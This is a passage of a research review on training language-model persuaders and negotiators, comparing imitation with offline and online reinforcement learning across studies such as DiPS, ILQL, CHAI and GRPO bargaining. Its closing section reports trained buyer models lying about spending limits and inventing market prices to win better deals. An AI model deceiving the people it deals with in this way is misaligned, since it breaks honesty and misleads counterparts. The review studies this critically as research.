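The results from PPDPP and GDP-Zero both show a model failing to act on consequences it can predict. Apart from the optional imitation stage, PPDPP learned about consequences only from copies of ChatGPT, which played the seller and judged the outcome. ChatGPT's own idea of how a seller reacts was enough to train a planner that outbargained plain ChatGPT, so plain ChatGPT's weaker choices don't show that it knew too little about the consequences. PPDPP simulates conversations only during training, whereas GDP-Zero does so at every turn.

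PPDPP's result is limited because the test also used ChatGPT as the seller. ChatGPT may predict its own replies well but people's much less well, in which case the planner has learned how to handle one program. A planner that learns from human conversations could add knowledge that the model lacks, but researchers would have to show that it works with people.

In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) built a planner of this kind for an emergency operator who has to persuade residents to leave before a wildfire arrives. At each turn, the planner picks one of several operator personas, and GPT-4o-mini writes the reply using a description of that persona and examples of its dialogues. They trained the planner on evacuation dialogues with offline reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 if the resident agreed to leave. Much of this data came from an earlier exercise in which people played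 the operator and experimenters controlled the residents.

The researchers compared DiPS with a plain prompt and with a prompt that included retrieved examples but no personas. They tested all three on simulated residents, then on people playing residents, and then on a revised simulation.

| Resident | Plain prompt | Retrieved examples | DiPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 81% | 78% | 63% |
| People | 42 of 54 | 35 of 54 | 44 of 54 |
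| Simulated, revised | 88% | 78% | 92% |

With people, DiPS persuaded two more residents than the plain prompt, which is no evidence of a difference. Its clearer lead in the last row came after the researchers made the simulated residents more demanding and gave DiPS fuller descriptions of each strategy and of residents' likely concerns. A stranded driver, for example, wouldn't agree without a transport plan. Without the strategy descriptions, DiPS fell to 80%, below the plain prompt.

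The choice of persona matters. In the revised simulation, picking personas at random succeeded 78% of the time, and keeping an unsuitable persona throughout succeeded 51% of the time. But the plain prompt, which used no personas, succeeded 88% of the time. Much of what the planner learned may therefore have been how to avoid unsuitable personas.

Human operators in earlier studies provide only a rough comparison because different people played the residents. On the four characters common to both sets of trials, human operators succeeded 89% of the time and the three automated versions together succeeded 72% of the time. Most of the gap came from cases that needed practical arrangements. Human operators persuaded the stranded driver 93% of the time and the automated ones 50%, often because the model wrote plausible sentences without committing to send a vehicle. The automated operators also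 did much worse when participants made new demands or departed from the expected script, with success rates dropping from 77–84% to 47–60%. Choosing a better persona is unlikely to solve either problem.

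## Imitating dialogues compared with reinforcement learning on the same dialogues

Zhang and colleagues trained their wildfire planner on recorded dialogues using implicit Q-learning, a form of offline reinforcement learning that estimates how well a conversation is likely to end after each move. They could instead have used the same recordings to train it to imitate the speakers. The choice between these methods matters most when the recorded speakers made good moves but seldom combined them in the same conversation.

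### Joining good parts of different conversations

Suppose half of the recorded fundraisers ask for a donation directly and succeed 30% of the time. The other half begin with the question about children, but 80% of them ignore the answer and succeed only 20% of the time. The rest fit their request to the answer and succeed 50% of the time. On average, fundraisers who begin with the question succeed 26% of the time, so it looks like a slightly worse opening than the direct request. (These numbers are invented too.)

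| Learner | Opens with the question | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates every conversation | 50% | 28% |
| Imitates only the successful conversations | 46% | 31% |
| Picks the opening with the best average result | Never | 30% |
| Values each opening by the best move that can follow it | Always | 50% |

Like the diamond in the card game, the question is a good opening move that most speakers don't follow up well. Only the learner in the last row gives the question full credit.

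Reinforcement learning can produce a whole strategy even if no dialogue in the data contains all of it. For example, everyone who asks about children might ignore the answer, and fitting appeals might appear only in conversations where the stranger mentioned children unprompted. Reinforcement learning can still combine the question from the first set of conversations with the appeal from the second, which researchers call stitching. Imitation training does not favor such combinations because it does not compare the outcomes of conversations.

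Stitching depends on the learner treating similar situations alike. If the state is the whole conversation so far, conversations that begin differently never reach exactly the same state. The network therefore has to treat conversations in which a stranger has mentioned having two children as similar, however the subject came up. A pretrained language model is a good starting point because it has already learned which differences in wording matter.

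### The value update and the reweighting rule

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, turned this idea into a training method for language models. The method estimates two quantities. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the long-run reward to expect after making the move *a* in the conversation *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the value of *s*, assuming good play from there on. Training adjusts *Q* to make this error small over the recorded moves:

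$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

Here *r* is any immediate reward and *s*′ is the conversation after the partner has replied. The question about children brings no immediate reward, so its *Q* moves towards the value of the conversation after the stranger answers. Over repeated updates, the final result affects the *Q* of earlier and earlier turns, back to the opening.

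The obvious way to set *V* would be to take the highest *Q* among all possible utterances. But the network has only seen the results of utterances in the data, and some of its guesses about others will be far too high. Taking the maximum would pick out exactly those mistakes. Snell and colleagues instead fit *V* to the recorded moves alone, with a lopsided error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\right|\left(Q(s,a) - V(s)\right)^2\right]$$

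The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. When τ is 0.5, *V* is the plain average over the recorded moves. When τ is 0.9, a move that turns out better than *V* counts nine times as heavily as one that turns out worse, so *V* rises towards the best recorded move. In the charity example, the value of the position after the stranger's answer is 0.26 with τ at 0.5, 0.35 with τ at 0.8, and 0.41 with τ at 0.9. At the two higher settings, asking the question has a higher value than making the direct request, which is valued at 0.30.

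The estimates then change how the language model writes:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{copy}}(a \mid s)\; e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

π_copy is a model trained only to imitate the same dialogues. The move's advantage, *Q* − *V*, is how far the move's value exceeds the position's value, and β sets how strongly the advantage counts. In the example, the imitator fits its request to the answer 20% of the time. The fitting request is worth 0.5 and the generic one 0.2, so setting β to 8 multiplies the odds of the fitting request by about 11 and raises its share to 73%. Snell and colleagues apply the rule to each token, which is faster than scoring whole replies.

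This kind of training can make a rare strategy common, or combine moves that no speaker combined. But an utterance that the imitator gives zero probability stays at zero, however valuable it is.

### When the gain is large

Snell and colleagues tested the method on a game in which one model asks questions about a hidden picture and another answers. The questioner loses a point each turn until the answers identify the picture. In a harder version, it also loses two points whenever the answer is "yes" or "no", so it has to choose questions by the kind of reply they will get. All the learners used GPT-2 Small and the same human dialogues.

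| Training | Identify the picture | Also avoid yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −5.25 | −10.85 |
| Imitation of the best dialogues | −5.07 | −7.48 |
| Reweighting by average value | −5.14 | −5.91 |
| Full method | −5.21 | −5.57 |

With the original scoring, the differences between imitation and reinforcement learning are within the margin of error. The people who asked about the pictures were already good at identifying them, so there was little to improve. But they had no reason to avoid yes-or-no questions, and when the score penalised those, the full method lost half as much as the imitator. The advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation therefore depends on how far the recorded speakers fall short of the goal being scored.

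About 94% of that improvement came from reweighting by average value, which takes account of results but doesn't assume good play afterwards. Valuing moves by their best continuation added only the last third of a point. A test on about 215,000 games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, gave a similar result. People had posted these games online showing only the colours of the letters, so the researchers filled in words that fitted. The imitator made 2.61 wrong guesses per game, reweighting by average value cut this to 2.23, and the full method cut it to 2.13. Stitching can make a large difference in examples built to need it, but most of the gain in these two tests came simply from taking outcomes into account.

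### CHAI, an early negotiator

*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) had already applied offline reinforcement learning to haggling, using dialogues in which online workers played the buyers and sellers of goods advertised on Craigslist. The system plays the seller. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned to imitate the dialogues generates five replies, which the system combines with five possible prices. A small network trained on the recorded outcomes scores all 25 combinations, and the system usually chooses one with a high score.

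Against five bargaining programs, the best version of CHAI sold the item 89% of the time and earned 0.67 of the list price per negotiation, counting a failed sale as zero. The language model without the scoring network sold it 33% of the time and earned 0.21. Dividing revenue by the sale rate gives about 0.76 of the list price per sale for CHAI and 0.64 for the language model alone, so most of the gain came from closing more sales. CHAI didn't earn measurably more than the best earlier system, which chose from hand-designed types of move and earned 0.66.

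Sixteen people also bargained with a simpler version of CHAI. They rated it far more coherent than the imitator (3.91 out of 5 against 2.66), although the two were about equally fluent. For example, when a buyer offered $3,000 for a flat listed at $3,395, the imitator offered it for $2,200. It had learned how sellers talk but not that they want a higher price. The study measured only the quality of the conversations, so it doesn't show whether CHAI got better prices from people.

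### Learning from imagined conversations

Recorded dialogues with known outcomes are scarce. In 2023, Hong and colleagues replaced them with dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They prompted the model to invent different kinds of customers, then to write conversations with each kind in which the agent succeeded or failed. Finally, the model revised the conversations so that customers no longer volunteered their preferences at the start. The researchers trained a much smaller model, GPT-2, on the revised conversations with implicit language Q-learning.

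The trained model had two tasks: explaining a technical concept at the right level, and recommending one of 18 holiday activities. Twelve people tried both the trained model and GPT-3.5 itself, which was prompted to gather information about the user, and rated each out of 5.

| Rating | Teaching: GPT-3.5 | Teaching: trained GPT-2 | Travel: GPT-3.5 | Travel: trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplished the task | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
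| Sounded natural | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Asked useful questions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

GPT-3.5 tended to open with a long questionnaire, whereas the trained model asked one short question at a time and built on the answer. People clearly preferred the trained model's approach. On travel, though, the models' scores for accomplishing the task differed by only 0.3 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the ratings.

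Results were similar in a simulation with 50 travellers played by GPT-3.5. The trained model reached the right answer sooner and with shorter messages, but hardly more often. Its first recommendation was right 44% of the time, against 18% for the prompted model. By the end of the conversation, the success rates were 86% and 82%, a difference of two travellers. The researchers point out that the simulated travellers stated their tastes plainly, which made the task easy for both models. The prompted model, also GPT-3.5, often suggested several activities at once, which the first-recommendation measure penalises.

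Despite these results, GPT-3.5 may have known how to ask good questions, since it wrote the conversations the smaller model learned from, although with detailed instructions and a round of revision. Much of the difference in the ratings may come from the length and format of the messages, so prompting GPT-3.5 for one short question at a time would have been a stronger baseline.

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models to imitate the same imagined dialogues, either all of them or only the successful ones. Because they expected little difference in typical conversations, they wrote three difficult openings for each task, played the human themselves, and showed the dialogues to the 12 users. The users rated the reinforcement-learning model 3.9 in teaching and 3.8 in travel for accomplishing the task, and the imitation models between 1.4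 and 2.4. When a traveller in one dialogue worried about the cost of a suggestion, the model that imitated only successful dialogues ignored the worry, whereas the reinforcement-learning model offered something cheaper.

That failure makes sense, because discarding the unsuccessful dialogues also discards many of the dissatisfied customers. A value learner can use those dialogues to learn which replies lose a customer. But each task had only three openings, all chosen because they were likely to be hard for an imitator, so the ratings are weak evidence of how often the difference would matter. The margins of error, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points, reflect disagreement among the raters, not how the results might change with other openings.

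### Rewriting conversations in hindsight

Reinforcement learning can't combine good moves that are missing from the data. In 2024, Hong and colleagues tried to supply them by rewriting human dialogues from *Persuasion for Good*. GPT-3.5 read each finished conversation, picked three places where the fundraiser could have done better, and wrote an improved line for each. The idea is that a mistake is easier to spot once the donor's reaction is known.

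A fine-tuned copy of GPT-3.5 then continued the conversation from one of the improved lines. The researchers fine-tuned it on human dialogues because untuned models made donors too agreeable. They sometimes used a version trained on the least successful conversations. A language model estimated the donation at the end. These additions made the dataset five times its original size. The researchers used the expanded dataset to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, again with implicit language Q-learning.

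They tested the result on 400 simulated conversations per method, with GPT-3.5 as the donor, and on 15 people. Everyone could give up to $2 and keep the rest. The table shows average donations, with standard deviations after the ±.

| Fundraiser | Simulated donors | People |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with a strategy prompt (ProCoT) | $0.40 ± 0.22 | $0.51 ± 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 with search (GDP-Zero) | $0.35 ± 0.18 | $0.42 ± 0.45 |
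| Imitation of the best human dialogues | $0.42 ± 0.15 | $0.31 ± 0.45 |
| Imitation of the best human and rewritten dialogues | $0.51 ± 0.24 | $0.35 ± 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning on dialogues written from scratch | $0.64 ± 0.21 | $0.52 ± 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning on human and rewritten dialogues | $0.85 ± 0.27 | $0.57 ± 0.75 |

With simulated donors, reinforcement learning on the rewritten data raised more than twice as much money as the strategy prompt. It also raised two-thirds more than imitating the best quarter of the same data, which is the closest comparison here between reinforcement learning and imitation. The lead with simulated donors is much too large to be due to chance.

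The trained model's lead over the strategy prompt shrank from $0.45 in simulation to $0.06 with people. If each of the 15 people talked to each fundraiser three times, there were 45 conversations per fundraiser. Treating these as independent gives a 95% range of about −$0.19 to +$0.31 for the difference with people. The true range is probably wider, because each person had several conversations and because the paper reports only nine per person, too few for three with each of six fundraisers. A study would need about 1,600 independent conversations per fundraiser to detect a $0.06 difference reliably. This one is too small to show whether the trained model did better than the prompt with people, but it suggests that most of the advantage in simulation didn't carry over.

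The reinforcement-learning model raised $0.22 more than the matching imitator, which is also within the range that chance could produce. People rated the imitator's conversations much less natural (2.3 against 3.8), so it may have raised less money because it wrote badly.

Hong and colleagues attribute the larger gap in simulation to the donors, half of whom were told to be unfriendly or sceptical. The prompted models often gave up when a donor expressed doubts, while the trained one tried to answer them. This explanation is plausible, but GPT-3.5 played the simulated donors and had also produced most of the training data, so, as with PPDPP, the trained model may have learned to handle GPT-3.5 better than it handles people. The search baseline, GDP-Zero, was also weak. To keep it fast, the researchers allowed only ten rehearsals per reply, a setting at which it had shown no real benefit in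 its original tests.

In a second experiment, people talked with a model about a personal problem and rated their distress before and after. Distress fell by 1.7 points with the reinforcement-learning model, 1.4 with the model trained to imitate the rewritten data, and 1.2 with GPT-3.5 given a basic reasoning prompt. This is better evidence than the donation results that the reinforcement-learning model outperforms prompted GPT-3.5, but its lead over the imitation model could again be due to chance.

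Both of these studies by Hong and colleagues use baseline models from 2022 and 2023, so their comparisons between training and prompting are out of date and don't show how much offline reinforcement learning would add to a current model. Researchers still compare reinforcement learning with imitation. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025), human experts rated a price negotiator trained with several rewards above one trained by imitation.

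### How imitating persuaders can weaken a negotiator

In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026), a requester tries to raise money from a holder, which has $100 and instructions to keep as much of it as possible. Across 1,049 games among 15 models, which model played the holder explained 47% of the variation in how much money changed hands, while which model played the requester explained 2%. Leaving out the most extreme models narrowed the gap to 22% against 4%. So the result can depend more on the listener than on the persuader, much as in *A Thousand Faces*.

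The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to imitate 8,000 persuasive dialogues on subjects such as charity, health and finance. The assistant was always the persuader, so the data contained almost no examples of it declining a request.

| Qwen3-8B | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the money obtained as requester | 9.1% | 19.8% |
| Share of the money given away as holder | 12.4% | 83.5% |
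| Chance of giving something on the first turn | 14% | 71% |
| Average amount given on the first turn | $4.71 | $29.78 |

The improvement as requester comes mostly from technical failures in the original model's games. Of its roughly 70 games in that role, 35 ended on the first turn because of such a failure, and the researchers counted them as raising nothing. Without those games, the original model's share would be about 18%, close to the tuned model's 19.8%. Fine-tuning on persuasion may therefore have done little to improve the model's ability to persuade.

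The model's collapse as holder is too large for a fault of that kind to explain. The likely cause is that imitation changes the probability of each kind of reply, and the same weights produce replies in both roles. The training dialogues rewarded warm, encouraging language about giving, and the researchers had added a short empathetic opening to most of the assistant's turns. No example showed the assistant protecting its own money. A holder that begins its reply with sympathy for the cause is then more likely to continue with a gift, because such replies usually continue that way. In the model's private reasoning, words associated with complying became about twice as common, and words associated with resisting fell by two-thirds.

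This would mean that the model learned a manner of speaking more than a strategy for getting money, since a good strategist would change its behaviour when its role changed. Sadab and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on dialogues that included refusals, so the missing refusals may not be the whole cause, and the empathetic openings could be enough to produce the change by themselves. The original model also ran through a commercial service while the tuned one ran locally in compressed form, though this seems unlikely to explain a change of 71 points.

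Offline reinforcement learning on the same dialogues might not have prevented the problem. Without examples of a holder refusing, a value learner has no data from which to estimate the value of refusing. The reweighting rule would also start from a model trained to imitate these dialogues, which would seldom refuse.

Imitation produced the opposite result when the examples fitted the role. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 842 turns by two Grok models in games where the holder had kept everything. Its losses as holder fell from 95% of the money to 1%. A program that always said no would do as well, so this is not evidence of planning, but it shows how quickly a model can learn a useful habit by imitation.

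They also trained Qwen3-4B on 595 turns from games in which two DeepSeek models had raised money. The amount it raised as requester rose from 44% to 68% over 48 matched games, a gain of 24 points (95% interval: 9 to 40). An earlier run of 24 games showed a gain of 15 points, which could have been due to chance. Imitation can probably improve a persuader too if the examples come from effective persuaders.

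## Reinforcement learning through negotiation and persuasion with simulated partners

Recorded dialogues don't show how a partner would have reacted to a different move. A model that holds new conversations during training can try that move and learn from the reaction. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) first showed that this works for negotiation in ordinary language. Two speakers had to divide some books, hats and balls, which they valued differently. Small networks first learned to imitate people playing this game, then bargained for points with a simulated partner.

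The networks became tougher negotiators. Some asked for an item they didn't value so that they could concede it later, a move that only helps in a later turn. But when both partners kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language because they earned points only for the outcome, not for their English. The researchers therefore trained one partner and kept the other fixed. Later studies start with far more fluent models but still have to prevent training from damaging their language.

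### Scoring conversations against each other

Most of the recent negotiation studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model plays the same scenario several times, with the same item and the same private limits. The conversations differ because the model samples its words at random. A program scores each result, and training compares each score with those of the rest of the group. Bergemann and colleagues calculate the advantage of conversation *g* as

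$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

The numerator is the conversation's reward minus the group's average reward, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a buyer can pay up to $100, the seller can go down to $60, and the reward is the buyer's share of the $40 between them. With invented results, a group of four conversations might look like this:

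| Buyer's opening offer | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $85 | Deal at $90 | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| $75 | Deal at $80 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| $60 | Deal at $70 | 0.75 | +1.34 |
| $30 | No deal | 0 | −1.34 |

The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the third conversation's advantage is 0.375 divided by 0.28, or 1.34. Training makes the buyer's words in the second and third conversations more likely and those in the other two less likely. Leaving out some safeguards that limit the size of each update, the weights move in the direction

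$$\sum_g \hat{A}_g \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{buyer's tokens}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^g \mid \text{conversation before } t)$$

The buyer reads the seller's words as part of the conversation, but the inner sum leaves them out because the buyer didn't choose them. Including them would train the buyer to write the seller's lines.

Every word the buyer writes in a conversation gets the same advantage, so a greeting in the third conversation gets as much credit as the $60 offer. Over many groups, the greeting's credit cancels out because it appears in good and bad conversations alike. A useful opening appears more often in good ones, so an early move that brings no immediate gain can become more common, although this takes many conversations. Tabacof and Joglekar used eight conversations per scenario and 16 scenarios per update, for a total of 13,312 conversations over 104 updates.

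If all the conversations in a group end with the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Training also cannot reward an opening the model never tries. The method usually penalizes moving too far from the original model, which also helps preserve its language.

### Learning to haggle

Liu and colleagues used this method to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 buyer on 802 products from Amazon. The seller was a copy of the same model without this training. The buyer's reward was its share of the surplus, as in the example, or zero if there was no deal. If the buyer offered more than its budget, the negotiation ended with a reward of −1. In some scenarios the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so the buyer did best by walking away.

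Before training, the buyer tended to open close to its budget. In one test, it could spend $56 on a beauty product listed at $70. It opened at $50, the seller asked for $60, and the buyer immediately offered its full $56. In its private reasoning, the buyer treated the budget as a target.

Training changed this in four phases.

| Training iterations | Opening offers | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Fall sharply | The buyer gets better prices |
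| 12–20 | Reach a first low point | Many negotiations end in deadlock |
| 20–30 | Rise slightly | The deal rate recovers |
| 30–60 | Fall again | The deal rate stays near 90% and conversations get longer |

The first three phases happen because each opening offer is compared with the others in its group. As long as most offers are close to the budget, a lower one does best. Once most are so low that the seller refuses, a more moderate one does best.

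Liu and colleagues attribute the fourth phase to persuasion, arguing that the buyer has learned to keep the seller talking while it holds out for a lower price. The evidence fits this explanation, but it would look much the same if the buyer had only learned to time its concessions better, or if the seller gave in to anyone who persisted. A direct test would keep the buyer's sequence of prices and replace its arguments with plain statements of each offer. If the seller still agreed, the arguments were contributing little.

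On 128 new products, with the same seller, the trained buyer did far better than any other model.

| Buyer | Deals reached | Share of surplus per deal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 30B | 92% | 84% | 0.77 |
| Same model before training | 73% | 24% | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92% | 44% | 0.40 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 91% | 37% | 0.34 |

The trained buyer had practised against this seller and GPT-5.4 had not, so the table overstates the difference in their general bargaining skill. Comparing the trained buyer with the same model before training is more informative, because it shows how large a change 60 iterations of training can make.

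Opening aggressively also works for models not trained to negotiate. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models of 2025. The most successful model made extreme first offers, then conceded enough to reach a deal. It won the largest share of the surplus and had the highest deal rate. The most accommodating buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came last on both measures, winning 24% of the surplus and closing 86% of possible deals.

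### Model size and learning rate

Tabacof and Joglekar tested whether small models gain as much from this training as large ones. They trained four Gemma 4 models, from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters, to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms as sellers. On some terms, such as price, one side's gain is the other's loss. Other terms matter more to one side than to the other, so both can benefit from a trade. Each side knows only its own priorities.

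Contracts again score from 0 to 1, and failing to reach a deal scores −0.3. During training, the researchers also subtracted a little for badly formatted messages and for prolonging the negotiation. They then tested every version in the same 1,152 negotiations.

| Seller | Before training | Standard learning rate | Tripled learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
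| Gemma 4, 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| Gemma 4, 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.515 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.504 | – | – |

At the standard learning rate, the gain grew with model size, from +0.001 for the smallest seller to +0.078 for the largest. The learning rate controls how far the weights move in each update, and the training records show that the smallest model's weights had barely moved. Its small gain therefore doesn't show that it can't learn to negotiate. With the rate tripled, it gained 0.037 after only 56 updates, compared with 104 updates at the standard rate. The 4.5B model gained 0.089 at the tripled rate, more than the largest model did at either rate.

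Size may not explain the trend at the standard rate. The two smaller models have a different internal design from the two larger ones, and the largest used 6 to 13 times as much computation as the smallest for the same number of updates.

After training, the 12B seller with the tripled rate beat Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.086 and GPT-5.6-Terra by 0.097. These margins overstate the effect of training, which added 0.076, because the seller was already level with both commercial models beforehand.

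After training at the tripled rate, the two larger sellers also usually named specific terms in their first message. The 12B model did so in 77% of negotiations, up from 2.4% before training, and the 31B model in nearly 100%, up from 26%. If the buyer had accepted those first terms unchanged, the sellers would have scored about 0.75. The final deals were worth about 0.13 less, so the sellers asked for a lot and then gave some of it up. This opening isn't necessary for a large gain, since the 4.5B seller used it in only 21% of negotiations.

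Much of what the sellers gained came from the buyers. For the two larger models at the standard rate, the buyer lost about 90% as much as the seller gained, and the combined value of the deals didn't measurably change. At the tripled rate, the buyer lost about half as much as the seller gained, and the combined value rose. These sellers had become somewhat better at finding trades that help both sides, which is harder than pushing on price because it depends on what the other side wants.

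How a model is tested can affect its scores more than training does. An early version of Tabacof and Joglekar's software removed the seller's prose before the buyer saw it, cut the negotiations to half their intended length and used the wrong sampling settings. Correcting these faults changed some scores by up to 0.4, more than four times the largest gain from training. All the published results come from the corrected version.

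### When the reward teaches the wrong thing

Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train them in bargaining with GPT-4.1. Imitation made the models hold out for better terms, and reinforcement learning largely reversed this. As a buyer against GPT-4.1, the 8B model got 22% of the surplus per deal before training, 41% after imitation and 20% after reinforcement learning.

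The 14B seller improved slightly over the whole process. Against o3-mini, the original model closed 94.5% of the possible deals and took 33% of the surplus in each, or about 31% per negotiation. After both stages, it obtained 36%.

The researchers blame the reward, arguing that the model learns to close deals because walking away earns no surplus. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also gave zero reward for no deal and their buyer's share rose. The 8B buyer's results are further evidence, because reinforcement learning reduced the surplus it was meant to increase, even against GPT-4.1, the buyer's training partner. After imitation, the buyer closed about 70% of the possible deals and kept 41% of the surplus in each, which averages about 28% per negotiation. After reinforcement learning, it couldn't have averaged more than 20%, even by closing every deal.

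Other parts of the reward may have contributed. Surplus was worth at most 1 of the 2.5 points, and the other 1.5 were for sending valid commands and making consistent offers, which a buyer can do at any price. A negotiation that grew too long for the model's memory earned nothing. Both rules favour short, orderly negotiations over hard bargaining, but the researchers didn't test their effect separately.

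The reward also failed to discourage deals when no price suited both sides. In those cases, the 8B seller made a deal with o3-mini 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Selling below cost scored zero for surplus, the same as walking away, and could still earn full marks for consistency. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' penalty of −1 for exceeding the budget reduced how often their buyer did so, from 10% of negotiations before training to 0.1% afterwards.

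### New partners and new games

Liu and colleagues tested their trained buyer against a seller it hadn't trained with, GPT-5.4. It reached a deal in 75% of negotiations, compared with 91% when GPT-5.4 was also the buyer, but it got better prices. The size of its lead is uncertain because the paper gives 0.408 both as the average reward and as the share of surplus per deal, which can't both be right if a quarter of the negotiations failed. If 0.408 is the share per deal, the trained buyer averaged about 0.31 over all negotiations. That would still be well ahead of the GPT-5.4 buyer, which averaged about 0.17 by the same calculation.

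In other tests, the seller was instructed to beg, insult the buyer or refuse nearly everything. The trained buyer's average reward was 0.70 with the begging seller, 0.50 with the insulting one and 0.12 with the stubborn one. GPT-5.4 scored 0.38, 0.13 and about zero with the same sellers. These tests changed the seller's manner through its prompt, so they are weaker evidence of transfer than the test with a different model.

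In Tabacof and Joglekar's experiments, the smallest seller model, trained at ten times the standard learning rate, showed the clearest failure of transfer. Its overall score rose by 0.050, but it gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, which is related to its training partners, and showed no measurable gain against Claude Sonnet 5.

Its language had also deteriorated. Stray fragments of computer code appeared in 92% of its messages, and more than half of them began with "I appreciate". Some contained unfilled placeholders, such as one for its speciality. In negotiations that ended without a deal, it repeated the same refusal to concede until time ran out. Yet by the usual measure it had moved less from its original behaviour than the 31B seller at the tripled rate, which passed all four checks the researchers had planned in advance. Limiting how far a model moves from its original behaviour is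 therefore not enough to keep its language from deteriorating.

Gains from training may also fail to carry over to a new subject. The researchers kept used-car sales out of training, and only two of the eight sellers trained at the standard and tripled rates improved detectably on them. With 128 car negotiations per seller, the test could easily have missed a real gain.

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more broadly in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. They trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for each of six games, then tested every copy on all six. The reward depended only on the final result, scaled from 0 to 1. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that uses a second network to predict the reward instead of GRPO's comparison with a group.

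| Game | Before training | Trained on this game | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Haggling over Craigslist goods | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Agreeing a job contract | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Buying in a marketplace | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The trained copies averaged 0.62, about the same as GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but below GPT-5.5's 0.71. The gains were largest in the two games about price. In the marketplace, the original buyer opened at an average of 96% of the most it could pay and revealed its limit or budget in 62% of its first messages. After training, it opened at 36% and almost never revealed the limit.

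Skill at one game carried over mainly to similar games. Training on Craigslist raised the marketplace score from 0.17 to 0.49, and training on the marketplace game raised the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.50. Training on meetings, however, lowered the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.17 and the job-contract score from 0.48 to 0.31. A model can therefore learn to bargain well in one setting and become worse in another, which counts against the idea that this training teaches a single general skill.

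Most of the transfer from Craigslist to the marketplace may come from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Hua and colleagues had to begin the Craigslist training with imitation because the original model opened below its target price only 3% of the time and reinforcement learning alone failed to improve it. A model trained only to imitate Craigslist dialogues already scored 0.44 in the marketplace. If reinforcement learning started from that model, imitation produced about 85% of the improvement in the marketplace. On Craigslist itself, imitation raised the score only from 0.32 to 0.40, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.58.

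Training order matters when one model has to learn all six games. Hua and colleagues put the meeting game first, where it could do the least harm, and placed the two price games next to each other. The resulting model averaged 0.63, compared with 0.56 for a model trained in an order that deliberately reversed these choices.

They also trained a model by imitation to write down what its partner wants and how the partner will respond to its next move. Prompting the original model to do this lowered its average over four games from 0.45 to 0.35. Training it to copy GPT-5.2's predictions and moves raised the average to 0.55, while copying the moves alone raised it to 0.50. In a separate evaluation on the same four games, the reinforcement-learning copies gained 0.12, so imitation with predictions achieved roughly three-quarters of that gain. Models that predicted the partner's next action more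 accurately tended to negotiate better, but how accurately they guessed the partner's preferences had little relation to how well they negotiated.

### Bluffing and invented facts

Rewarding only results does not encourage a model to be truthful unless lying lowers the reward. With the $56 budget, Liu and colleagues' trained buyer opened at $10 and raised its offer to $25 and then $30. It then told the seller it could go no higher, which was false because it had $26 left. The seller agreed to $30.

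After imitation learning, the share of messages in which Hua and colleagues' Craigslist buyer mentioned prices elsewhere on the market rose from 4% to 30%. The game supplied no such prices, so the buyer had made some of them up. This is less conventional than bluffing about a limit, which is common in human haggling. Reinforcement learning then added more talk of firm limits and final offers. The reward was not responsible for all of the dishonesty, since the invented comparisons came with imitation learning.

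The same training also made the model less likely to reveal its private target price. The Craigslist buyer stated this price in 53% of its messages before training and in 1% after imitation. Keeping a limit private and lying about it both help a negotiator get a better price, and a reward based on price alone doesn't distinguish between them.

### Rewarding changes in belief

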